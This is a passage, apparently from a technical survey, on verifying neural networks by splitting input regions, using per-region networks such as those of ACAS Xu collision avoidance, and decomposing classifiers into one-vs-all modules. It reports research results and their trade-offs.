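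They tested this on networks with fewer than 40 hidden neurons that detect obstacles in tiny images. For 5×5 images, the proof took 25 seconds with splitting, including listing the regions, and 132 seconds without it. For 7×7 images, the proof took 1,406 seconds with splitting, while direct verification timed out at 10,000 seconds. But on networks that multiply between two and eight numbers, listing the regions took so long that direct verification was faster in every case. One seven-number network took 244 seconds with DISCO and 0.05 seconds without it. The obstacle tests used a general-purpose SMT solver and the multiplication tests used a specialized optimization solver, so DISCO may have looked better on the images partly because direct verification was slower there.

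An engineer can reuse the list of regions for other properties. For one four-number network, making the list took 13.1 seconds and saved 4.7 seconds on the proof, so it would save time overall after three properties of similar difficulty. Most of the networks had ten to a hundred times fewer regions than the best known theoretical limit, but the number still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

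A verifier may need only a few of these cuts, provided it can make them at an angle. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

The output never exceeds 1, but the second neuron switches along the diagonal line x = y, and box-shaped regions can't follow a diagonal. Some box always has a corner at (1, 1), however finely we divide the square. The second neuron is active in part of that box and inactive in the rest, so the symbolic upper bound stays slightly above 1. A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem, because the output is x on one side and y on the other.

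In a deeper network, the line along which a neuron switches can bend. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, therefore uses straight-line bounds on the neuron's value to create up to three regions: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where it could be either. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer regions than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases, and in one case it needed 64 where ReluVal needed about 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each slanted region. Hjort and Rezine did not compare it with newer verifiers, and it is not guaranteed to finish.

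### Networks whose regions are easy to list

In some kinds of network, the lines where neurons switch are straight. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this to prove that two such kinds can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons, if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed.

The simpler kind of network has one hidden layer. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. A verifier can list these regions efficiently and solve a linear program on each. With five inputs, the maximum rises to about 79 million regions, so the work grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs.

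The other kind is the two-level lattice network, which takes the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minimums. The first example can be written this way, as f(x) = max(0, min(x, 1)). Its regions can meet only where two of the functions 0, x and 1 are equal, at x = 0 and x = 1. Between those points the functions stay in the same order, so the same one determines the output.

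Any ReLU network can be rewritten as a two-level lattice, but the lattice may need exponentially more neurons, which would cancel the benefit. The result is also unlikely to extend to every deep network, because verification is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input.

### Making sure the regions cover everything

If a program checked the first example on the ranges 0 to 0.9 and 1 to 2, it would miss the inputs between 0.9 and 1 and could report a false property as proved. A program that keeps splitting a region it can't settle might also never stop. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) aimed to rule out both problems in the verifier VERAPAK. They used Dafny, a programming language with machine-checked proofs, to model the part of VERAPAK that divides the inputs.

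VERAPAK usually chooses the inputs with the widest ranges and cuts each range into equal parts. For example, cutting two ranges into four parts each gives 16 boxes. Davis and colleagues proved that the new boxes lie inside the old one, don't overlap, and have the same total volume, so they cover it without gaps.

The proof that VERAPAK stops relies on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The smallest gap between two 32-bit floating-point numbers is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so a program can halve a range of width 1 at most 149 times. With five inputs, each with a range of width 1, it can make at most 745 cuts before a region is too small to divide. But 745 rounds of halving could produce 2⁷⁴⁵ regions, far too many for any computer to check. The proof holds even if every check returns "unknown", so it guarantees that the program stops but not that it reaches an answer.

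These proofs describe a model that uses exact real numbers, but VERAPAK is written in Python and rounds its results. Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations. They had to allow for small rounding differences, so they could have missed a very narrow gap. They also assume that the external verifiers VERAPAK uses to check each region are sound.

### Rounding inputs to a finite grid

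Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid bounds by adding a layer that rounds each input to the nearest point on a grid. Inputs that round to the same point produce the same output, so a program can verify the network by running it once per grid point. Running it with the same software as the deployed system removes any difference in floating-point rounding between the verifier and the real network.

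They trained their own collision-avoidance networks because the training data for the original ACAS Xu networks was not public. Their grid had 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Checking all of them took 0.38 seconds for a network with 250 hidden neurons and 0.87 seconds for one with 700. ReluVal took 0.62 seconds to check a single property on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger. That property involved only 60 grid points, so enumeration could check it in 0.002 seconds.

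Unlike the other methods here, rounding changes the deployed network, and the proof applies only to the network with the rounding layer. In the first example, rounding x to the nearest 0.5 changes the output at x = 0.6 from 0.6 to 0.5. Jia and Rinard found that their larger network recommended the same action as the lookup table it was trained on at 98.54% of grid points, but rounding leaves grid points unchanged. For inputs between grid points, they rely on earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest table entry still gave effective advice.

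### Networks with many inputs

The main objection to dividing the input space is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If we cut every input's range into ten parts, five inputs give 10⁵ boxes, which a computer can check quickly. A 28×28 image has 784 inputs and gives 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Even cutting each pixel's range in half gives about 10²³⁶ boxes.

Adaptive splitting avoids most of these boxes by dividing only the regions that are still unsettled, and only along the inputs that matter most. This works well when a few inputs account for most of the uncertainty. But if an output depends equally on all 784 pixels, halving one pixel's range narrows the output range by less than 0.1%, so splitting any one pixel makes almost no progress. Wang and colleagues' results on a digit classifier show the limits of adaptive splitting. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust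 at the smallest perturbation and 721 at the next. As the perturbation grew further, the number fell quickly toward zero and more and more queries ran out of time.

Another response is to split on neurons, because one split fixes a neuron's state no matter how many inputs feed into it. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of split with a one-hour limit per query. The table shows how many queries each method solved.

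| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | Marabou alone, 1 core | Input splits, 8 cores | Neuron splits, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Taxiway images | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Digit images | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On networks with five inputs, splitting on inputs did slightly better than splitting on neurons. On images, splitting on inputs did worse than running Marabou alone, even with eight times as many cores. Marabou already splits on neurons when necessary, so dividing the inputs first mostly produced more problems that were nearly as hard as the original.

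Two further techniques raised the number of digit queries solved from 203 to 214. One tries to fix neurons' states before any splitting begins, by assuming that a neuron is in its less likely state and using a Marabou run of up to two seconds to try to prove this impossible. The other sets which of a neuron's two states Marabou explores first.

The number of neuron splits can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have far fewer inputs than hidden neurons, which favors splitting inputs. The digit networks in this test had 784 inputs and between 100 and 400 hidden neurons, which favors splitting neurons. A large image classifier has many inputs and many hidden neurons, so neither kind of split is enough unless good bounds decide most of the neurons first.

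## The case for a separate network in each region

A designer can train a separate network for each input region and deploy all of them with a selector that picks which one to run, rather than dividing the inputs only for a proof. Each network can be small, so it runs quickly and is easier to verify, but together the networks replace the original and may not match it. The best-documented example is ACAS Xu.

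### Why ACAS Xu has 45 networks

When another aircraft, called the intruder, is nearby, ACAS Xu issues one of its five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design used a table of scores instead of a neural network. Engineers computed a score for each advisory in millions of possible encounters. Seven values describe an encounter: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

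Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version was 180 times smaller but still needed over 2 GB to hold five scores for each of 120 million encounters. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they wanted something under 120 MB for the existing ones.

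Julian and colleagues first trained a single network of about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the table's entries. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed from the table at more than 6% of entries. The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. The training therefore penalized errors more heavily if they could change the chosen advisory. With ordinary squared error, the network kept the table's turning advisories 72–74% of the time, and with the new penalty it kept 90–94%.

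That solved the storage problem, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up. The system may face 30 intruders at once and must consider several possible positions for each, so it has to run the network hundreds of times a second on slow hardware. Removing connections did not help enough, because the error rate had doubled by the time 60% of them were gone.

So Julian and colleagues split the table into 45 parts, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. They trained a separate network on each part, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the large network. Only one of these small networks runs for each encounter, so computing an advisory became 3% faster than using the table. The 45 networks together have about as many parameters as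 the large one, so splitting didn't save storage.

Using separate networks also made verification easier. The previous advisory and the time are constant within each network, which leaves five inputs instead of seven. The versions that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 hidden neurons each, while a single network with 600,000 parameters in six equal layers would have about 2,000 of them. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan described the ACAS Xu networks as benchmarks for verification methods in their 2019 paper, *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*.

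The networks remain research prototypes, but a related system for airliners, ACAS Xa, is in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa gained approval for European airspace in March 2025.

### What the split cost in accuracy

Julian and colleagues compared the 45 networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. In the results below, a reversal is a switch from one turning direction to the other, and a split alert is one that the system ends too early and has to repeat.

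| | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| With one penalty moved outside the networks | 1.564 | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Final version | 1.451 | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first version had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Part of the problem was a penalty in the table that discourages the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty makes the "clear of conflict" score drop suddenly by 15 or more. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it reproduces such a drop badly, and fitting the drop reduces its accuracy elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' outputs with a formula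 instead. The final version also accounted for adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores during flight.

These changes brought the rate of near-collisions slightly below the table's. If every simulated encounter counted equally, there were about 1,451 near-collisions with the networks and 1,472 with the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reversals were still more common with the networks than with the table.

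The single large network had done better in an earlier simulation, with 18% fewer near-collisions than the table. Splitting could plausibly hurt performance, because separate networks can't share what they learn about similar encounters. But the earlier simulation used different encounters and an older version of the table, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the split.

### Proving safety despite the errors

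Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified, open-source systems modeled on the ACAS X family. One of them, VerticalCAS (VCAS), tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Together they replace a 1.22 GB table with 103 KB of networks and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

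The 12,000-fold saving comes partly from the table covering 39 possible vertical speeds for the intruder, while the networks assume that the intruder flies level. The matching part of the table would take up about 31 MB, which is about 300 times the size of the networks.

When the networks disagree with the table, as they do 5% of the time, their advisory isn't necessarily dangerous. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore analyzed where the aircraft could end up if the pilot followed the networks, rather than how often the networks matched the table. This is called closed-loop analysis because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which affects the next advisory.

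They divided the possible encounters into 653,600 small cells. For each cell and each network, they used ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give somewhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 hours of processor time. Their program then started from every cell with the maximum time remaining and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories. It repeated this step until it reached a near-collision or the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

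If the intruder flew level and the pilot accelerated exactly as assumed, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. A vertical gap of less than 100 feet at that point counts as a near-collision. The proof still held when the accelerations could vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, though the guaranteed gap shrank to 101 feet. It failed when they could vary by 6, but the system may still be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

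The analysis found that when the pilot took three seconds to respond, repeated reversals in the system's advice could lead to near-collisions. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older instruction to climb may pass above the intruder, and the system then reverses its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof without retraining by adding a rule outside the networks that blocked a second reversal.

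Their other system, HorizontalCAS (HCAS), issues turn advisories and has 40 networks. These agreed with the table more often, 97.9% of the time, but the safety proof was more fragile. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet if both aircraft turned at exactly the assumed rates, but failed when those rates varied slightly. The two results aren't directly comparable because the horizontal geometry is harder to analyze, but they show that a high rate of agreement doesn't ensure a robust proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then built a new table that issued alerts more readily and retrained the networks on it. The new networks were provably safe even when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second.

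### Storing the exceptions

Another way to handle the errors is to find every input where the networks disagree with the table and keep the table's answer there. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* and called the stored part of the table a safety net. Pagetti (2023), who worked on the project, describes it as a backup for when the networks do not replicate the table well.

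The method divides the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighboring entries in the table. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network can give anywhere inside. If the network might give one that the table doesn't give for that box, the program stores the box and its table entries. In flight, the software uses the table's answer if the current encounter lies in a stored box, and otherwise runs the network.

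Damour and colleagues tested this with both aircraft at the same altitude and at constant speeds, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. The fast verifier DeepPoly settled most of the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took two to three days for the rest. Letting the speeds vary would give about 121 times as many boxes, so at the same pace the exact solvers would need at least eight months on the same computer.

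Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used a simpler check. They ran the HCAS and VCAS networks at every point in the tables and stored the points where the networks were wrong. They also trained the networks to output only the best advisory, not the individual scores. The table below compares the results. A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | Damour and colleagues | HCAS, Christensen and colleagues | VCAS, Christensen and colleagues |
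|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Agreement with the table | 95.4% or 95.8%, depending on the network | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | disputed (see below) | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 162 kB or 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | disputed (see below) | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues give the total size of the networks in the earlier study as 122 MB for one design and 218 MB for the other. The first figure is hard to reconcile with only 50 neurons per layer, since 45 such networks with six hidden layers would take up about 2.4 MB.

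The HCAS table took up 40.6 MB, about nine times as much as the safety net. For VCAS, the saving is about sixfold. They also report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS, but that figure is relative to the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X table, and HCAS is a far smaller system than ACAS Xu.

A plain list of advisories would be smaller than either safety net. The safety net returns only an advisory, and only at grid points, so a list with one byte per point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more efficiently would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the list to about 17 MiB. Networks may save more space on the full ACAS Xu, which has far more possible encounters. However, the full system also needs the scores to account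 for uncertain positions and multiple intruders.

### Agreement at points and agreement over boxes

Checking grid points is weaker than checking boxes because a network can be right at every grid point and wrong in between. Suppose the table lists "turn left" for intruders at 1,000 and 2,000 feet. A network may output "turn left" at both distances but "turn right" at 1,500 feet. A sound check of the whole box would find this error, which a check of the grid points would miss.

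Like Jia and Rinard, Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding each encounter to the nearest grid point before checking the store or running a network. The system then always gives the table's answer for the rounded encounter, which may be wrong for the actual one. The box method needs no rounding because its guarantee covers the inputs between grid points.

The box check is more lenient than a point check in one respect. If the table gives different advisories at different corners of a box, Damour and colleagues accept any of them anywhere in the box. A network that outputs "turn right" at a corner where the table gives "turn left" would fail a point check, but it could pass the box check if the table gives "turn right" at another corner. In the 87% of their boxes where the table gives only one advisory, the box check is strictly stronger.

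Both checks also use the table as the definition of correct behavior, so even a perfect safety net would reproduce the table's mistakes. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table itself allowed 1.472 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

### The selector and the borders between regions

Proofs about the individual networks cover the whole system only if the selector runs each network on the inputs for which it was verified. HCAS, for example, chooses a network by rounding the time until loss of vertical separation down to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds. If a software error ran the 60-second network with 5 seconds left, a proof about the 5-second network would not apply.

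Even a correct selector can choose the wrong network if its input is wrong. Suppose the time estimate can be off by 2 seconds. HCAS runs the 30-second network whenever the estimate is between 30 and 40 seconds, so the true time could be anything from 28 to 42. Proving the system safe would require checking that network over the wider range. The previous advisory doesn't cause this problem, because it comes from the system itself and is known exactly.

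The output can also jump where two regions meet. Suppose the original function is f(x) = x for x between 0 and 2, and someone trains two replacements:

g(x) = 0.9x for x below 1  h(x) = 1.1x for x from 1 to 2

Both replacements stay within 0.2 of the original. The original satisfies the property "changing x by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.1", and so does each replacement on its own region. The two together violate it, because the output jumps from about 0.9 to 1.1 at x = 1. A single ReLU network can rise very steeply, but it can't jump like this. To prove a property like local robustness near a border between regions, a verifier therefore has to consider both networks at once.

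Safety nets also have borders, where a stored box and the network beside it may give different advisories for nearly identical encounters. This is sometimes correct, since the table must switch from one advisory to another somewhere, but an engineer can't rule out an unwanted switch by checking the network alone.

### Passing from one network to another

In ACAS Xu, each network's output helps to choose the next network. If the network for a previous left turn advises a right turn, and the network for a previous right turn advises a left turn, the aircraft would change direction every second, even though each answer could be reasonable on its own. Julian and Kochenderfer found this possibility in HCAS when they allowed for position errors of up to 5%. Many cells could receive both a strong left and a strong right turn whatever the previous advisory was, so the researchers couldn't prove the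 system safe. Allowing for the errors also made ReluVal's part of the analysis about 100 times slower.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues included the selector in their analysis of ACAS Xu in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). They considered two aircraft at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks could run, one for each previous advisory. At each step, their program found every advisory that the current network might give, followed each one separately, and used it to choose the next network. With five possible advisories each second, this could produce 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, branches in 20 seconds. To avoid this, the program merged similar situations that had the same advisory, so that at most five remained at each step. Merging makes the analysis less precise, but it remains sound.

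Clavière and colleagues divided the possible starting situations into 198,764 boxes, with the intruder 8,000 feet away and both aircraft flying at constant speed. After about 12 days, they had proved that the aircraft would not collide for 90.3% of the starting situations, but for only about 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the left or right. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis checked positions once a second, while this proof also covered the moments in between. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in the unproved situations, though doing so would add another selector.

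Some of ACAS Xu's failures are real. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from near-collisions. For each group of near-collisions, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the five networks that might have been in control to see which could have given the necessary advisory. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or they reached a starting position where the aircraft were far apart.

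To make this manageable, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that they could run the networks instead of analyzing them. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer, until they found near-collisions that also occurred in the system without rounding. These occurred even though they had assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. When they limited the drone's speed more tightly, they could prove the rounded system safe.

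Verifiers had already proved many properties of the individual ACAS Xu networks, for example that a network advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. As Bak and Tran point out, such properties concern a single advisory and can't establish that a series of advisories keeps the aircraft apart. The near-collisions show that checking the networks one at a time is not enough. They don't show that splitting the network was a mistake, since a single network could fail in the same way.

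Clavière and colleagues' proof covers 20 seconds of flight, by which time they expected the encounter to be over. Other systems must stay safe indefinitely, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present a method for proving this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. In a follow-up, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), Teuber points out that such proofs assume exact arithmetic, and extends the method to cover small errors in sensing, computation and control.

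### Training each network to be safe in its region

ACAS Xu's designers trained the networks first, and researchers looked for safety proofs afterward. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) first work out which controllers would be safe in each region, then train a separate network for each region, constrained to stay within that set of safe controllers.

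For example, suppose a robot moves along a line. Its goal is anywhere below 0, and an obstacle lies beyond 3. At each step, the controller adds a number u to the robot's position. We divide the line into region A from 0 to 1, region B from 1 to 2, and region C from 2 to 3. We divide the possible controllers into a "backward" family, with u between −1 and 0, and a "forward" family, with u between 0 and 1.

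In region C, a forward controller could take the robot as far as 4, so only the backward family is safe. In regions A and B, a forward controller can take it no farther than 3, so both families are safe. The analysis also has to look beyond the next step, because if region C had no safe family, any controller that could enter C would be unsafe too.

Sun and Shoukry's families are sets of linear formulas, which suits ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. During training, their program adjusts the weights so that every linear piece of a region's network stays within a safe family. It then joins the networks into one large network, with extra fixed-weight layers as the selector. The safety proof still holds when the robot moves from one region to another, because the program has already checked where every controller in a safe family could take the robot.

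This guarantees that the robot avoids the obstacle but not that it reaches the goal. In the example, a network that always outputs 0 is safe, but the robot never moves. Sun and Shoukry steer training toward families that could reach the goal, then verify the result. If verification fails, they may need to retrain only some of the regional networks. This would be impossible with a single network whose weights affect every region.

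The guarantee also depends on an accurate mathematical model of how the robot moves, and it covers only starting points in regions where a safe family exists. Sun and Shoukry tested the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle. The method works best when there are few variables, as does dividing the inputs into boxes for a proof.

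## The case for one binary classifier per class

A designer can also divide a network by its outputs, using one binary classifier for each class. This scheme, called one-vs-all or one-vs-rest, is older than neural network verification. Each classifier has a simpler task than the whole network, so it may be small enough to verify. An engineer can also replace one classifier without changing the others.

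### How one-vs-all works

To build a one-vs-all digit recognizer, an engineer trains ten classifiers on the same images. The classifier for the digit 3 treats images of a 3 as positive examples and images of all other digits as negative examples. It outputs a score, g₃(x), which should be positive for a 3 and negative for anything else. To classify a new image, the engineer runs all ten classifiers and picks the digit with the highest score. As *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) points out, each class then has its own model that people can inspect.

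*In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* (Rifkin and Klautau, 2004) argued that this simple scheme is as accurate as any other if the binary classifiers are well tuned. Many researchers had reported otherwise, and Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, attributed some of their results to poor tuning. One study had used support vector machines (SVMs), a standard kind of binary classifier, on satellite images. One-vs-all had an error rate of 40.9%, while four other schemes had rates between 13.3% and 27.8%. When Rifkin repeated the test with better settings, all five schemes had error rates between 7.9% and 8.2%. He chose one setting using the test data, which makes all five rates look better than they should, but he found that this setting had little effect on the results.

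Rifkin and Klautau then compared one-vs-all with all-pairs, which trains a classifier for every pair of classes. Over ten data sets, one-vs-all was clearly better on two and clearly worse on three. Its biggest loss was on a data set with 48 classes and 531 examples, where its error rate was 53.7%, compared with 42.8% for all-pairs. All three data sets where it did worse had far fewer examples of some classes than of others, but so did four where the two schemes did about equally well. These experiments used SVMs, so they don't show that one-vs-all works equally well with neural networks.

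One-vs-all training also makes balanced data imbalanced. With 100 equally common classes, each classifier has 99 negative examples for every positive one, so a classifier that rejected every input would be right 99% of the time. High accuracy for each classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will work well together.

### When no classifier accepts an input, or several do

A classifier accepts an input if its score is positive. If several classifiers accept the same input, or none does, the highest score decides the class, but this works only if the scores are comparable. *A pragmatic approach to multi-class classification* (2016) describes comparability as the most fundamental requirement of such schemes. Separately trained classifiers may not meet it. Multiplying all of one classifier's scores by ten wouldn't change which inputs it accepts, but it could give that classifier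 the highest score on an input that belongs to another class.

Some inputs are so ambiguous that every classifier is right to reject them. Suppose an image has a 40% chance of belonging to class A, 35% of belonging to B and 25% of belonging to C. Each probability is below one half, but A is still the best guess. Rifkin explains that an SVM's score, given enough data, approaches +1 when the probability is above one half and −1 when it is below, so all three classifiers would tie at −1. Training with squared error avoids the tie because the scores then follow the probabilities. On one data set where one-vs-all had done worse than all-pairs, switching to squared error reduced the one-vs-all error rate from 79.7% to 72.7%, about the same as for all-pairs.

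### Training new classifiers or cutting up an old network

One way to replace an existing multi-class network with a set of one-vs-all classifiers is to train a small new network for each class. These networks can learn from the original's predictions instead of the true labels, but nothing limits how much they differ from the original on inputs outside the training data.

The other way is to cut one module per class out of the trained network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, start by copying the whole network once per class and using only one score from each copy. Together, the copies make exactly the same predictions as the original, but each is as large as the original, so verifying them takes no less work. Lee and colleagues then remove neurons from each copy, which makes the modules smaller but can also change their scores.

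### What a verifier has to prove

To prove that a one-vs-all set assigns class y to every input in a region, a verifier must show that

g_y(x) > g_j(x) for every x in the region and every other class j.

In this coupled test, each comparison joins two networks because both scores must come from the same input. With ten classes, there are nine comparisons. If each classifier has 20 undecided ReLUs, each comparison involves 40 of them and up to 2⁴⁰ on/off patterns.

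The decoupled test checks each classifier alone. The verifier finds the lowest value of g_y in the region and the highest value of each rival score, and the proof succeeds if

min g_y > max g_j for every other class j.

The ten classifiers have about 10.5 million patterns in total, nearly a million times fewer than the nine coupled comparisons have. The decoupled test is sound because g_y is never below its minimum and no rival is above its own maximum. However, it is stricter than necessary because the minimum and maximum may occur at different inputs.

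For example, take g₁(x) = x + 1 and g₂(x) = x, for x between 0 and 2. Class 1 always wins by exactly 1, so the coupled test succeeds. The decoupled test fails, because the minimum of g₁ is 1 and the maximum of g₂ is 2. Cutting the range in half isn't enough, since each half gives a tie. Cutting it into thirds works:

| Range of x | Minimum of g₁ | Maximum of g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
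| 2/3 to 4/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| 4/3 to 2 | 7/3 | 2 |

The number of pieces grows as the winning margin shrinks. If g₁ were x + 0.01, the test would need 201 equal pieces. The number also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If x in both formulas were the sum of five inputs, each between 0 and 2, then even with the original margin of 1, each input's range would have to be cut into 11 equal parts, giving 161,051 boxes. The decoupled test therefore works best in regions well inside a class, where that class's classifier has a high score and the others have low scores, and worst where two scores rise and fall together.

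A multi-class network with ten classes also needs nine comparisons, but its scores share the same hidden layers, so a verifier can compute the difference between two scores without adding hidden neurons. The coupled test therefore involves fewer undecided neurons only if two of the binary classifiers together have fewer than the original network.

Sharing can also make the bounds tighter. Suppose a network has a hidden neuron h, with a value between 0 and 2, and computes the scores h + 1 and h. The first score is always 1 higher than the second, and the verifier can prove that it is higher without splitting. If two separate classifiers each have their own copy of h, interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so the first could be 0 while the second is 2, and the proof fails.

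Proofs from the decoupled test are easy to update. When the test succeeds, there is a threshold t that g_y always exceeds and no rival reaches. If an engineer replaces one classifier, the verifier only needs to check the new one against t, and everything it proved about the other nine still holds. With the coupled test, replacing the classifier for y would mean repeating all nine comparisons. Repair could also become simpler, since an engineer would search for new weights in one small classifier instead of the whole network.

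### Cutting a trained network into modules

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) cut networks into one module per class without retraining them. Their program makes a module for the digit 3 in three steps.

1. It runs the network on up to 1,000 training images of a 3 and removes the connections of hidden neurons that are off. It stops removing connections once only a tenth of those into the output layer remain. The result tends to classify every image as a 3, because it has lost the parts that recognize other digits.
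2. It runs the original network on images of other digits and restores connections of the neurons that switch on. The module can then reject some inputs.
3. It merges the nine outputs for the other digits into a single "not 3" output by averaging their weights. It also merges neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute only to the other digits.

To classify an image, the program runs all ten modules. If exactly one module accepts the image, that module's digit is the answer. Otherwise the program picks the module that gives its own digit the highest probability.

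Averaging the other outputs may seem risky, because the original network compares a 3 with its strongest rival, not with the average rival. But if the hidden layers stayed the same, averaging wouldn't change the final answer. Let s be the original score for a class and S the sum of all ten scores. The module's score minus the average of the others is

s − (S − s)/9 = (10s − S)/9.

S is the same for every class, so the class with the highest original score is still chosen. Any change in the answer must therefore come from the connections the program removed or altered.

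The second step was the hard one. In one version, Pan and Rajan used 1,000 images of the module's own class but only one image of each other class. On a digit network with three hidden layers, accuracy fell from 98.47% to 69.19%. In another version, they restored connections first and removed them afterward, which undid much of the restoration. Average accuracy over 16 networks was 22.93%. The version they adopted restored connections into an output only when an image gave that output a probability above 50%. Before the third step, this version lost an average of 0.29 percentage points of accuracy.

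The 16 networks had between one and four hidden layers of 49 neurons, and classified digits, letters, clothes or Japanese characters. After all three steps, their accuracy fell by an average of only 0.01 percentage points, but that average depends heavily on one letter network, whose accuracy rose by 3.45 points. Without it, the average loss is 0.24 points. The largest loss was in the three-layer digit network, whose accuracy fell from 98.47% to 96.33%, more than doubling its errors. The rise of 3.45 points is also a loss of fidelity in one sense, because the modules must have disagreed with the original network on at least 3.45% of the test images.

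Pan and Rajan extended the method to convolutional networks in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so removing a weight would affect every position. Their program instead records which neurons to switch off in each module, choosing only those that were inactive for every example it processed from the module's class. It then uses about as many images from other classes as from the module's own class to decide which neurons to restore.

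They tested this on nine networks, covering three sizes of the ResNet architecture and three sets of photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. The best version lost 1.77 points of accuracy on average. The worst loss was 6.7 points, from 85.3% to 78.6%, on a 10-class network.

### Reusing and replacing modules

Pan and Rajan were mainly interested in reusing parts of networks, as programmers reuse parts of software. In the 2020 study, they used two modules from the same network to tell two classes apart. On average, the pairs were as accurate as new networks trained for the same task, but some pairs were much less accurate. The modules for T-shirts and shirts were right only 52.4% of the time, little better than guessing, while a new network was right 84.7% of the time.

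Combining modules from networks trained on different data worked less well. Modules for one digit and one letter were 5.36 points less accurate on average than a network trained on both. Pan and Rajan also added modules for A and B to the ten digit modules, to recognize numbers written in base 12. The combined modules were 83.40% accurate, compared with 91.45% for a newly trained network. The digit modules came from a network trained only on digits, so they had not learned to reject letters. For convolutional networks, the average drop in accuracy across data sets was 12.06 points. Pan and Rajan reduced it to 7.63 points by adjusting each module using examples of the unfamiliar class.

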